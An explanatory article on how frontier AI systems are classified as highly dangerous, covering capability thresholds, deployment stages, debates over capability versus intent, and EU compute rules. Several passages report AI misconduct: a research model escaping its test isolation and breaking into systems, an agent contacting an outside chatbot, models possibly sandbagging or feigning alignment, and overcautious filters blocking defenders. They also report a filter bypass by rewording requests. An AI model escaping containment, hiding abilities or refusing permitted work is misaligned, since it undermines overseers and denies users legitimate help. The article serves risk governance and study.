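# Classifying AI systems as highly dangerous and the safety evidence required before deployment

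## What a danger classification is and when it is made

A danger classification is a judgment that an AI system has a capability that would let a person, or the system itself, cause severe harm, and therefore needs stronger protection than ordinary software. Severe harm means mass casualties, very large economic damage or a comparable catastrophe. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI, make most of these judgments. They classify their own models under policies they began to publish in 2023.

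The threshold for severe harm varies between policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the earliest of them, sets it at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Harm counts only if an AI model directly caused it and it would not have happened without the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, left harms such as misinformation and bias to other parts of its safety work.

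### Basic terms

The vocabulary comes from industrial safety and can be explained with the example of a sealed tank of chlorine at a waterworks. Chlorine is a *hazard*, a source of possible harm, because it is poisonous. An AI system's *capability* corresponds to the harm the chlorine could do to people nearby if it escaped, which depends on the substance and the amount, not on how careful the owner is. *Propensity* is the likelihood that harm starts without anyone intending it. It is higher for a tank with a corroded valve, which may leak on its own, than for a sound tank, which stays shut until somebody opens it. The *safeguards* are the steel walls, a lock on the valve, a gas alarm and empty land around the site. The *residual risk* is the risk of injury that remains with all of them in place.

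In AI, a capability of concern might be the ability to guide a novice through making a nerve agent. A model's propensity is how likely it is to act harmfully without being asked, for instance by breaking out of the computer environment where its developer runs it. Safeguards include refusals, filters on questions and answers, limits on who gets access, monitoring, and security against theft. A system with a dangerous capability can still have a low residual risk if its safeguards work well. The classification establishes whether the system has the capability, while the decision to release it depends on the risk that remains after the safeguards.

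The comparison fails in one respect. A chemist can look up chlorine's toxicity, which doesn't change, but developers have to test a new AI model to learn what it can do, and the results can surprise them. In 2023 Anthropic likened this to a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of developing a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost.

The label can also refer to either a set of precautions or the model that needs them. Anthropic loosely based its AI Safety Levels (ASL) on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for laboratories. A biosafety level is a set of precautions, and Anthropic meant "ASL-3" in the same way, but accepted that people would call a model "an ASL-3 model" if its capabilities called for ASL-3 precautions. Such a classification links what a model can do to the protection it needs. An unchanged model can therefore be reclassified. Anthropic allowed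 for moving a model from ASL-3 down to ASL-2 if defenses against biological or cyber attack improved, or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. It excluded information available from other companies' language models, because each company could then use another's recklessness to excuse its own.

### Model and system

A *model* is the trained network, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights that determine how the network turns an input into an output. A *system* is the model plus its surroundings, including its instructions, tools such as a web browser or a command line, filters, monitoring and users. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes thresholds as the points at which "a given model or system" warrants deeper inspection. The wording is deliberately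 broad, and there are good reasons to keep both terms.

A model that can only write text cannot break into a network, but perhaps it could if given a command line and an internet connection. For this reason, Anthropic counted an ability as the model's own if someone could bring it out with extra work costing less than 1 percent of the total training cost. That work could include fine-tuning (brief further training), better prompts, tools, and scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through a task in many steps. OpenAI attached a similar condition to Astra, the first model it placed at the top level of its cybersecurity scale. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, "with the right tools and access."

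Safeguards, by contrast, mostly belong to the system. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents runs alongside the model, so a thief who copies the weights does not get the filter. An inspector who tested only the finished product, with every filter on, might judge it correctly and still not know what a stolen copy could do. It therefore makes sense to test the model with the best tools available to judge how dangerous it is, and to examine the whole system, as people will use it, to judge how much risk remains. A new tool or a new group of users can make it necessary to repeat either assessment.

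### When a decision falls due

A model needs to be classified more than once, because a single decision just before release would come too late for some risks and too early for others. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) commits its signatories to assessing risk throughout a model's life, before and after it reaches the market. In practice, a decision is due whenever the model is about to become more capable, get more access or reach more users.

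A model can be dangerous before it is released. Anthropic used the term "containment risks" for the risks of merely possessing a powerful model, because someone may steal it or it may escape during internal use. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's capabilities outgrew the measures for containing it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a comparable rule with two levels. Systems at the "High" level need adequate safeguards before deployment, and those at the "Critical" level also need them during development.

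Events in 2026 made these rules matter in practice. In July, an OpenAI research model bypassed the controls that separated it from the internet during an internal cybersecurity test. It broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI had no plans to release the model, so a check tied to release would not have covered it. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and graded reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce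 structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind.

A smaller incident shows why response speed matters. On September 20, an agent in training used a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

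Developers use their own models at work, often well before the public can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats this **internal deployment** as a separate stage between research and external release, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developer intends) to prevent harm by itself. Much of that isolation ends when employees start using the model for ordinary work, and the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI first tests the model for specific failures, such as bypassing security restrictions, and replays records of past coding sessions to see how it tends to behave.

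Such tests can miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new evaluations. This is a reason to begin with cautious internal use, and a reason not to rely too heavily on clean test results. Companies have differed in how much outside testing they complete before internal deployment. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a survey of AI companies by a nonprofit that works on AI risk, one company answered that outside testers had finished their work only after broad internal deployment. Another answered that it had completed only the outside tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offense beforehand.

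A developer can next give **limited access** to the model, offering it to a small group whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI does this with Daybreak, a program for cyber defenders, and Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. Restricting who can use a model lowers the chance of misuse without changing what the model can do, so a model may be acceptable at this stage but not at the next.

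**General release.** Opening a model to the public brings in far more users, including some who will work hard to make it do harm. At this point, OpenAI runs more safety evaluations, publishes the results in a report called a system card, and has outside parties test its most capable models. After release, it looks for patterns of misuse across accounts, which a filter that judges one conversation at a time could miss. The decision is still largely reversible because the model runs on machines the developer controls. The developer can tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model, but it cannot undo harm that has already happened or take back what users have learned.

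**Release of downloadable weights.** The developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can copy them and run the model on their own hardware. The developer cannot recall the model after that, because it does not know where the copies are and cannot delete them. Filters and monitoring on the developer's servers no longer apply. The copies keep any refusals trained into the model, but a user can remove these by fine-tuning, at a small fraction of what the original training cost. If researchers discover a dangerous capability a year later, or better tools bring one out, the developer can publish a safer version and ask people to switch, but those who want the dangerous version will keep it.

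Releasing a model's weights is not reckless if the model has no capability that enables harm, because there would be no reason to recall it. But the evidence must cover any changes other people may later make to the model, and it cannot rely on safeguards outside the weights. Theft of the weights has the same consequences as a deliberate release, so developers tie the security of unreleased weights to the model's classification.

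### How the practice began

The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became the independent organization METR. It rests on if-then commitments, under which a developer must have certain safeguards in place, or stop, if a model turns out to have a certain capability. Anthropic adopted the first such policy on September 19, 2023. The policy defined ASL-2, which covered Anthropic's models of the time, and ASL-3. In an approach it described as partly "building the airplane while flying it," Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but committed to defining it before training any ASL-3 model.

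The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, prepared for the AI summit that Britain hosted in 2023, recommended setting thresholds and mitigations in advance, a practice it called "responsible capability scaling." OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed on December 18, 2023.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, more companies committed to a practice that a few already followed. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had sixteen signatories at first, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and China's Zhipu. Each promised to assess its models or systems throughout their life, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France. If a model reaches a threshold, the signatory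 may keep developing and deploying it only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below that threshold. If no mitigation can achieve this, it must not develop or deploy the model. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed to work on shared risk thresholds.

The commitments are voluntary, and their main weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Follow-through was also incomplete. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports twenty signatories by December 2025 and lists twelve companies with published policies. That list includes ten of the original sixteen signatories, but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, and eight give conditions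 for halting development.

California, New York and the European Union then began to require frameworks of this kind from frontier developers. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic credited the policy with encouraging both these laws and similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also conceded that fixed capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Anyone who classifies a frontier model today will probably face similar uncertainty.

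### The steps of a classification

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes traditional risk management as a way to identify, analyze and mitigate risks. For a frontier AI system, that work breaks down as follows:

1. Choose which models and systems to examine.
2. Write threat models, which are specific accounts of who or what could cause a harm and by which steps, and derive capability thresholds from them.
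3. Test the system against the thresholds, with enough effort to bring out the most it can do.
4. Decide how much residual risk is acceptable for the planned use.
5. Set out a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays within that limit.
6. Attack the safeguards to find out whether they hold.
7. Approve, restrict or refuse the release, and reopen the classification when the model, its tools, its users or the evidence change.

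## Why classification rests on capability and not on intent

The steps above start from what a system can do rather than from intent. Intent can mean the developer's purpose in building the system, a user's purpose in running it, or the goals the system itself pursues. All three affect how likely harm is, but none can determine whether the system belongs in the dangerous class.

### The developer's purpose

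Developers build general-purpose models to be useful at many things, and training can produce abilities that nobody set out to create. Anthropic described an example when it launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It asked the model to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The test used unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. Using only biological reasoning, the model outperformed specialized protein models, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task.

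The skill is useful for gene therapy, but Anthropic warned that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result is far from what designing a weapon would require. Still, an inspector who considered only Anthropic's aims would have had no reason to look for this skill.

Other people can use an AI system's capabilities in ways its developer never intended. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that general-purpose models can pose threats through their underlying capabilities "regardless of intended use." A developer's good intentions reduce the risk only if they lead the developer to build safeguards, such as filters and access limits, which an inspector can test directly.

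### The user's purpose

A model's only evidence of why a user wants an answer is the user's words and any context that comes with them. Those words often fit both a good purpose and a bad one. Skills and information that serve both are called *dual use*.

A dispute in June 2026 shows how little a request can reveal about intent. Anthropic had released the Mythos 5 model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that handed sensitive requests to a weaker model. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the filters. According to the security specialist Katie Moussouris, quoted in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026), they asked Fable 5 for a security review of code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the patches. *Anthropic's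 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model identified vulnerabilities and in one case supplied an exploit, a working means of attack. The US government put export controls on both versions of the model and lifted them after 19 days.

A programmer repairing a product and an intruder looking for a way in could both send a model the same request. If classification depended on the user's purpose, the same model would be classified as safe in one conversation and dangerous in the next, and anyone could change its class by lying about their purpose.

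A developer can check who its users are, but this protects against misuse only while no one else can access the model. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported in 2026 that Anthropic was investigating unauthorized access to Mythos through a vendor. Anthropic saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond that vendor, and the incident involved access to the model, not a copy of its weights. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any identity check or usage agreement. Capabilities can also spread through distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has identified large-scale attempts to do this with Claude and warned that the resulting models could reach the public without appropriate safeguards.

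### The system's own goals

Researchers cannot yet read a model's goals from its weights reliably enough to base a classification on them. They mostly infer goals from behavior, but a model might behave well during tests and differently once it has more power, a possibility researchers call deceptive alignment.

Even a developer with full access to its models can become less certain over time that they are safe. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low," attributing the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

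Some proposals leave the system's goals out of the classification. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sorts systems mainly by how autonomous, general and intelligent they are. The institute argues that a highly competent AI whose aims differ from ours is dangerous even if it is neither malicious nor conscious. This argument still depends on goals, because an equally competent system with reliably good goals would be less dangerous. The institute answers that companies have produced no evidence that they have solved the control problem. If researchers learn to verify a model's goals, this part of the case for classifying by capability will weaken.

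*Position* (2026) draws a related distinction between alignment, which depends on context and preference, and capability control, which sets hard limits that should hold even when someone tries to get past them.

### The argument from capability

The reasoning so far can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Without a harm-enabling capability, a system cannot give anyone meaningful help toward severe harm, or cause it by its own skill, whatever the intentions involved.
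2. Nobody can establish the intentions of the developer, every user and the system well enough, or keep them fixed for long enough, to rule out severe harm.
3. Tests before release can reveal many harm-enabling capabilities.
4. When harm could be severe and hard to reverse, the decision to look more closely should rest on something that the harm requires and that people can test in advance.

*Conclusion:* the decision to put a system under closer scrutiny should rest on its capabilities.

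Harm requires capability almost by definition, but a system can be dangerous without being unusually capable. A simple program that controls a dam's gates could flood a town because of the job people gave it. Laws that classify AI by its use exist partly to cover such cases, which a capability test would miss.

How much a developer knows about users' intentions depends on how it releases the model. It knows almost nothing about who will use published weights, but a good deal about thirty engineers given access under contract. Patterns of use also provide evidence of intent. This knowledge can justify giving some people access, but it applies only to a particular group of users at a particular time. It therefore works as a safeguard, and offers little protection if the model leaks.

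The premise about testing is the weakest of the four. As described above, Anthropic found that its biological tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately underperforming, so measured capability can depend partly on the model's goals. But one successful demonstration proves that a capability exists, whereas a system's goals can't be proven to be only good, however well it behaves. Capability tests therefore provide stronger grounds for classifying a system as dangerous than for deciding that it isn't.

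The final premise is a value judgment, and how convincing it is depends on what happens once a system is classified as highly dangerous. A few weeks of extra testing is a small burden compared with thousands of deaths, but a ban is a much larger one, especially if the system would have prevented harm elsewhere. The argument supports scrutiny, but refusing a release requires further premises about safeguards, benefits and alternatives.

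### Pathogens and dangerous activities in law

United States law controls the most dangerous pathogens through a list of "select agents." Officials decide what to list by considering how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether treatments or vaccines exist. A laboratory that keeps the anthrax bacterium must register with the government, and the staff who handle it must pass a federal security check, even if the laboratory's only aim is a better vaccine. A good purpose can help a laboratory get permission to hold the bacterium, but it does not take the bacterium off the list. The rules do exclude the Sterne strain, which veterinarians use to vaccinate livestock, because it is a weakened form of the bacterium.

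Purpose still matters in other parts of the law on pathogens. The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Purpose helps to identify a weapon, but the properties of the organism determine which laboratories need supervision. Classifying AI systems is more like deciding which laboratories to supervise, although AI systems are less stable than organisms. A biologist can identify a strain by sequencing its genome, whereas a model's abilities may change when somebody gives it new tools.

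Tort law, which decides who must pay for an injury, is a looser comparison. Most injury cases depend on whether the defendant was careless. Under *strict liability*, which American courts apply to activities such as blasting, a defendant must pay even without proof of carelessness. Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, a model jury instruction, makes someone who carries out such an activity responsible for harm "regardless of the amount of care used."

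The usual definition of an abnormally dangerous activity comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Both conditions limit the analogy. The first covers only the risk that remains after reasonable care, so it resembles a test of residual risk more than a test of capability. The second might exclude general-purpose AI, which people use every day. Shavell (2024) calls the common-usage condition a serious policy mistake because it exempts every dangerous activity that is widespread. Strict liability also determines only who pays after an injury, so it doesn't settle whether an activity may go ahead in the first place.

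Nuclear law deals more directly with other people's intentions. Kierans and colleagues explain that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm that third parties cause if its security was inadequate. They argue that AI companies should likewise be responsible for harm from their systems, even when someone else misuses them.

### The objection that safety is not a model property

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the best-known case against judging models on their own, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model. With a few exceptions, they argue, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at the model alone. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

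Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, while the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They make a similar point about disinformation: a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context later. For bioweapons, they argued in 2024 that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the agent.

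*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 paper by the same authors published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, extends the point to whole attacks. An attacker can divide an operation into innocent-looking tasks, such as reading public profiles and drafting a personal message. The harm comes from combining the tasks, which happens in the attacker's own software. The paper concludes that the main defenses belong downstream, in email scanners, secure browsers and checks on people who order biological materials.

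McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, such as the road layout and speed limits for a self-driving car. Frontier AI safety researchers typically look "upstream," at abilities that exist before anyone chooses an application.

The objection holds against anyone who would call a model safe after testing it alone, but a danger classification means only that a capability exists and calls for closer examination. Testers can also reproduce the combination of tasks by connecting the model to tools and checking whether it completes the whole attack. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar. They want red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, to track what adversaries can do with the newest models so that defenders get early warning.

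Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its deployment, and that ruling out either kind across the board is unhelpful. The biological evidence has also changed since 2024. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. An attacker would still need materials and equipment, so the case for controlling those remains strong.

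Narayanan and Kapoor are more skeptical about systems that pursue harmful goals of their own. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. They also expect a system to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important decisions. That check applies when organizations adopt a product, and the OpenAI research model that broke out of its test environment in July 2026 had not reached that stage.

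Much of the remaining disagreement is about what governments should do once a system is found to be dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that restrictions on release burden toolmakers for crimes that other people commit. Nuclear controls could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, but AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they say openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that the spread of powerful models could allow catastrophic misuse, but thinks a serious attempt to stop the spread would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

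These are strong arguments against treating a danger label as an automatic ban, but the label is still needed. A government that wants to strengthen hospitals or screen orders for synthetic DNA must know which new capabilities to prepare for. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves acknowledge that voluntary evaluations before deployment could give defenders more time if done well.

### Skills that defenders need

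Cybersecurity practitioners object that restrictions on finding flaws affect defenders as well as attackers, because a defender must find a flaw before repairing it. During the export controls of June 2026, nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the US government to reverse them. Alex Stamos, who organized the letter, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research." Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

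Filters can impose the same burden without a government order. Two practitioners writing for SANS, a security training organization, tried Fable for security work and "rapidly hit a wall." After the controls ended, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders."

Joshua Saxe gives the fullest version of the argument in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. He writes that attackers already get into most networks when they choose to, so more unknown flaws add little to their power. If a shortage of such flaws had been holding them back, AI should have produced a surge in successful attacks, and by mid-June 2026 he saw none. He argues that defenders have more to gain because they have a huge backlog of repairs and too few people. He also argues that openness helped defenders more than attackers in earlier disputes over encryption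 and over fuzzing, which finds bugs by feeding a program unexpected inputs. Saxe adds that he would support locking down a model if the evidence pointed that way.

Defenders have already gained from these models. Bruce Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, all since fixed. But attackers can exploit a flaw until somebody installs the repair. Fortune (2026) reported in April that AI was finding flaws far faster than companies could patch them. Resilient Cyber cites the security company Endor Labs' finding that maintainers had patched fewer than 5 percent of thousands of recently validated flaws in open-source software. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* describes a limited time to strengthen systems before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread. The absence of a surge in such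 attacks by June is therefore weak evidence about later months, particularly for hospitals and small public agencies that repair their systems slowly.

The balance between helping defenders and helping attackers probably differs between fields. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but nobody can protect people against a new virus that quickly. An argument for open access to software capabilities may therefore not hold for biology. In both fields, a capability's value to defenders bears on who should have it, but doesn't make it less dangerous in the wrong hands.

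### Capability without a path to harm

Another objection is that an ability creates no risk unless it can lead to harm in the setting where the system is used. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Jeffrey Snover imagines a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog." However intelligent the underlying model is, the system can only label pictures.

Snover is right about that system. But the limit on outputs is part of the surrounding software, so it would not protect anyone if a thief took the model without that software. New ways to cause harm can also appear later, when a user adds a tool or a supplier begins selling equipment that was once hard to find. This is one reason to record dangerous capabilities even when good safeguards are in place, much as a laboratory must register a pathogen that never leaves the freezer.

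But the objection does rule out labels based on impressive ability alone. The Future of Life Institute puts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in the same tier as the early language model GPT-3. Each is strong in one of the institute's three traits, but that reveals little about who might use either system to hurt people, or how. Anthropic's biological threshold is more informative because it specifies a kind of user and a harmful result. A classification based on capability still needs a threat model, because an ability should be called harm-enabling only if someone can describe at least a rough path from it to severe harm.

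### From the label to the decision

Anthropic's recent releases show that the label alone determines little. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. The model's capabilities call for scrutiny in both cases, but the safeguards and users differ, and so do the release decisions.

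Safeguards also have drawbacks that a decision-maker has to weigh. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, compared Anthropic's published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity filters interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Developers can block fewer harmless uses without changing their assessment of a model's capabilities. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. It still allowed every Fable 5.1 user to search source code for vulnerabilities, though its filters still blocked some other harmless or borderline uses.

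## Choosing which systems to examine

Testing one model in depth can take specialists weeks, and developers publish far more models than anyone could examine that way. Specialists therefore need a quicker test to choose which models to examine in depth. This test should happen early and include too many models rather than too few, because including a harmless model wastes some testing time, whereas leaving out a dangerous one may mean that nobody looks at it again before release.

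### Four yardsticks

A filter can sort systems by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, or by *capability*, what testers find they can do. It can also sort them by *estimated risk*, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, or by *intended use*, the purpose for which a provider offers them.

| Yardstick | Cost | Earliest use | Ease of gaming | Closeness to danger |
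|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A short calculation | Before training | Moderate: a developer can stay under the line by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers | Distant |
| Capability | Days to months of testing | Once there is a partly trained model to test | Harder, though testers may try too little and a model may underperform | Closer, but leaves out attackers and defenses |
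| Estimated risk | High: needs threat models and expert judgment | Rough forecasts before training, better ones after testing | Easy, because so much rests on judgment | Closest in principle, unreliable in practice |
| Intended use | Reading the provider's documents | When the provider describes the product | Easy unless someone checks the description against actual use | Good for accidents in a known setting, poor for misuse |

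*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Both proxies are imperfect. Two models trained with the same compute can differ in capability because one had better data, and equally capable models can differ in risk because criminals can get hold of only one of them. Estimating risk directly would avoid both problems, but past incidents provide little data. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which hold intelligence on who might misuse them.

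The three researchers therefore use each measure for a different purpose. Compute is the first filter, and capability thresholds trigger extra safeguards. A *risk threshold*, a limit on how likely a given harm may become, mainly helps to set the capability thresholds. A developer would first set the limit, such as a maximum rise in the chance that criminals use the system to cause a certain amount of damage. It would then trace how the model's abilities could lead to that damage and look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk passes the limit.

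A limit expressed in deaths or dollars applies equally to biology and cybersecurity, which makes it harder to be accidentally strict about one and lax about the other. It also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates of harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work, with one assessor judging how much a model helps an attacker acquire a pathogen and another judging how much it helps the attacker release it. Until such estimates become more reliable, they would use them to inform decisions but not to determine them.

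Companies have mostly adopted the part about capability, according to METR's count of their policies. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories define risk tiers by capability and may add risk estimates. Companies that do estimate risk may do so in words rather than numbers, as Anthropic did for catastrophic alignment risk. Koessler and colleagues expected capability tests to give much more certain results than risk estimates. Anthropic later admitted that its fixed capability levels were ambiguous, which suggests that the difference in certainty is smaller than Koessler and colleagues thought.

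### Calculating training compute

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens (short pieces of text). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the text through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

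A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations

This is just under the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 operations. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold. The model crosses it at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. If the estimate is 9 × 10^24, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. A developer this close to the threshold would be wise to treat the model as above it.

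The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of them at a time, and multiplying by the full number would overstate their compute. A developer can instead count chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed achieved in practice. In its worked example for Nvidia's H100 chip, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilization. At that rate, 10,000 chips reach 10^25 operations in a little over 23 days.

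Developers also have to know which computation counts toward the total. The Commission includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data that the developer discards. Suppose another 100-billion-parameter model generated 6 trillion tokens of training text, and the developer kept a tenth of them as part of the 15 trillion in the example. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 1.2 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25. That puts the model over the 10^25 threshold, although neither its size nor its training set has changed. The Commission excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of helper models that grade answers.

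### What the compute figure misses

The Commission also doesn't count the compute used to train the parent model in distillation. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 operations, then distills it into a 20-billion-parameter model using 10 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. If the parent has 500 billion parameters and privately generated 1 trillion of those tokens, generating them adds another 10^24. The total is still less than a quarter of the EU threshold, yet the smaller model may have inherited much of the parent's skill.

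Computation at the time of use doesn't count toward the training figure either. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. A user who has it reason for a million tokens, and repeats this 100 times to pick the best result, uses 100,000 times as much computation. The extra computation can turn a task that the model usually fails into one that it sometimes completes, especially when the user can check each attempt, for example by testing whether an exploit works. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length does count, because it changes the parameters.

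Changes that other people make to a model can also escape notice. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute.

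Compute is still useful as a first filter because it is the only one of the four measures that is easy to calculate and available before training starts. But a developer should also examine a model more closely for other reasons, such as when it is distilled from one that already has a dangerous capability, whatever its size, or when an older model is given powerful tools or much more compute at inference.

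### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act uses compute to create a legal presumption. *Article 51* of the Act, in the European Commission's text as of July 27, 2026, sets two conditions. A general-purpose AI model that meets either one is a model "with systemic risk":

- It has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks.
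- The Commission decides, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from a scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. Systemic risk is broader than severe harm because it also includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole.

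Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Because developers plan their computing budgets in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. Its duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not exclude a model because it has safeguards, since in its view such a model still poses risks that someone has to assess and manage.

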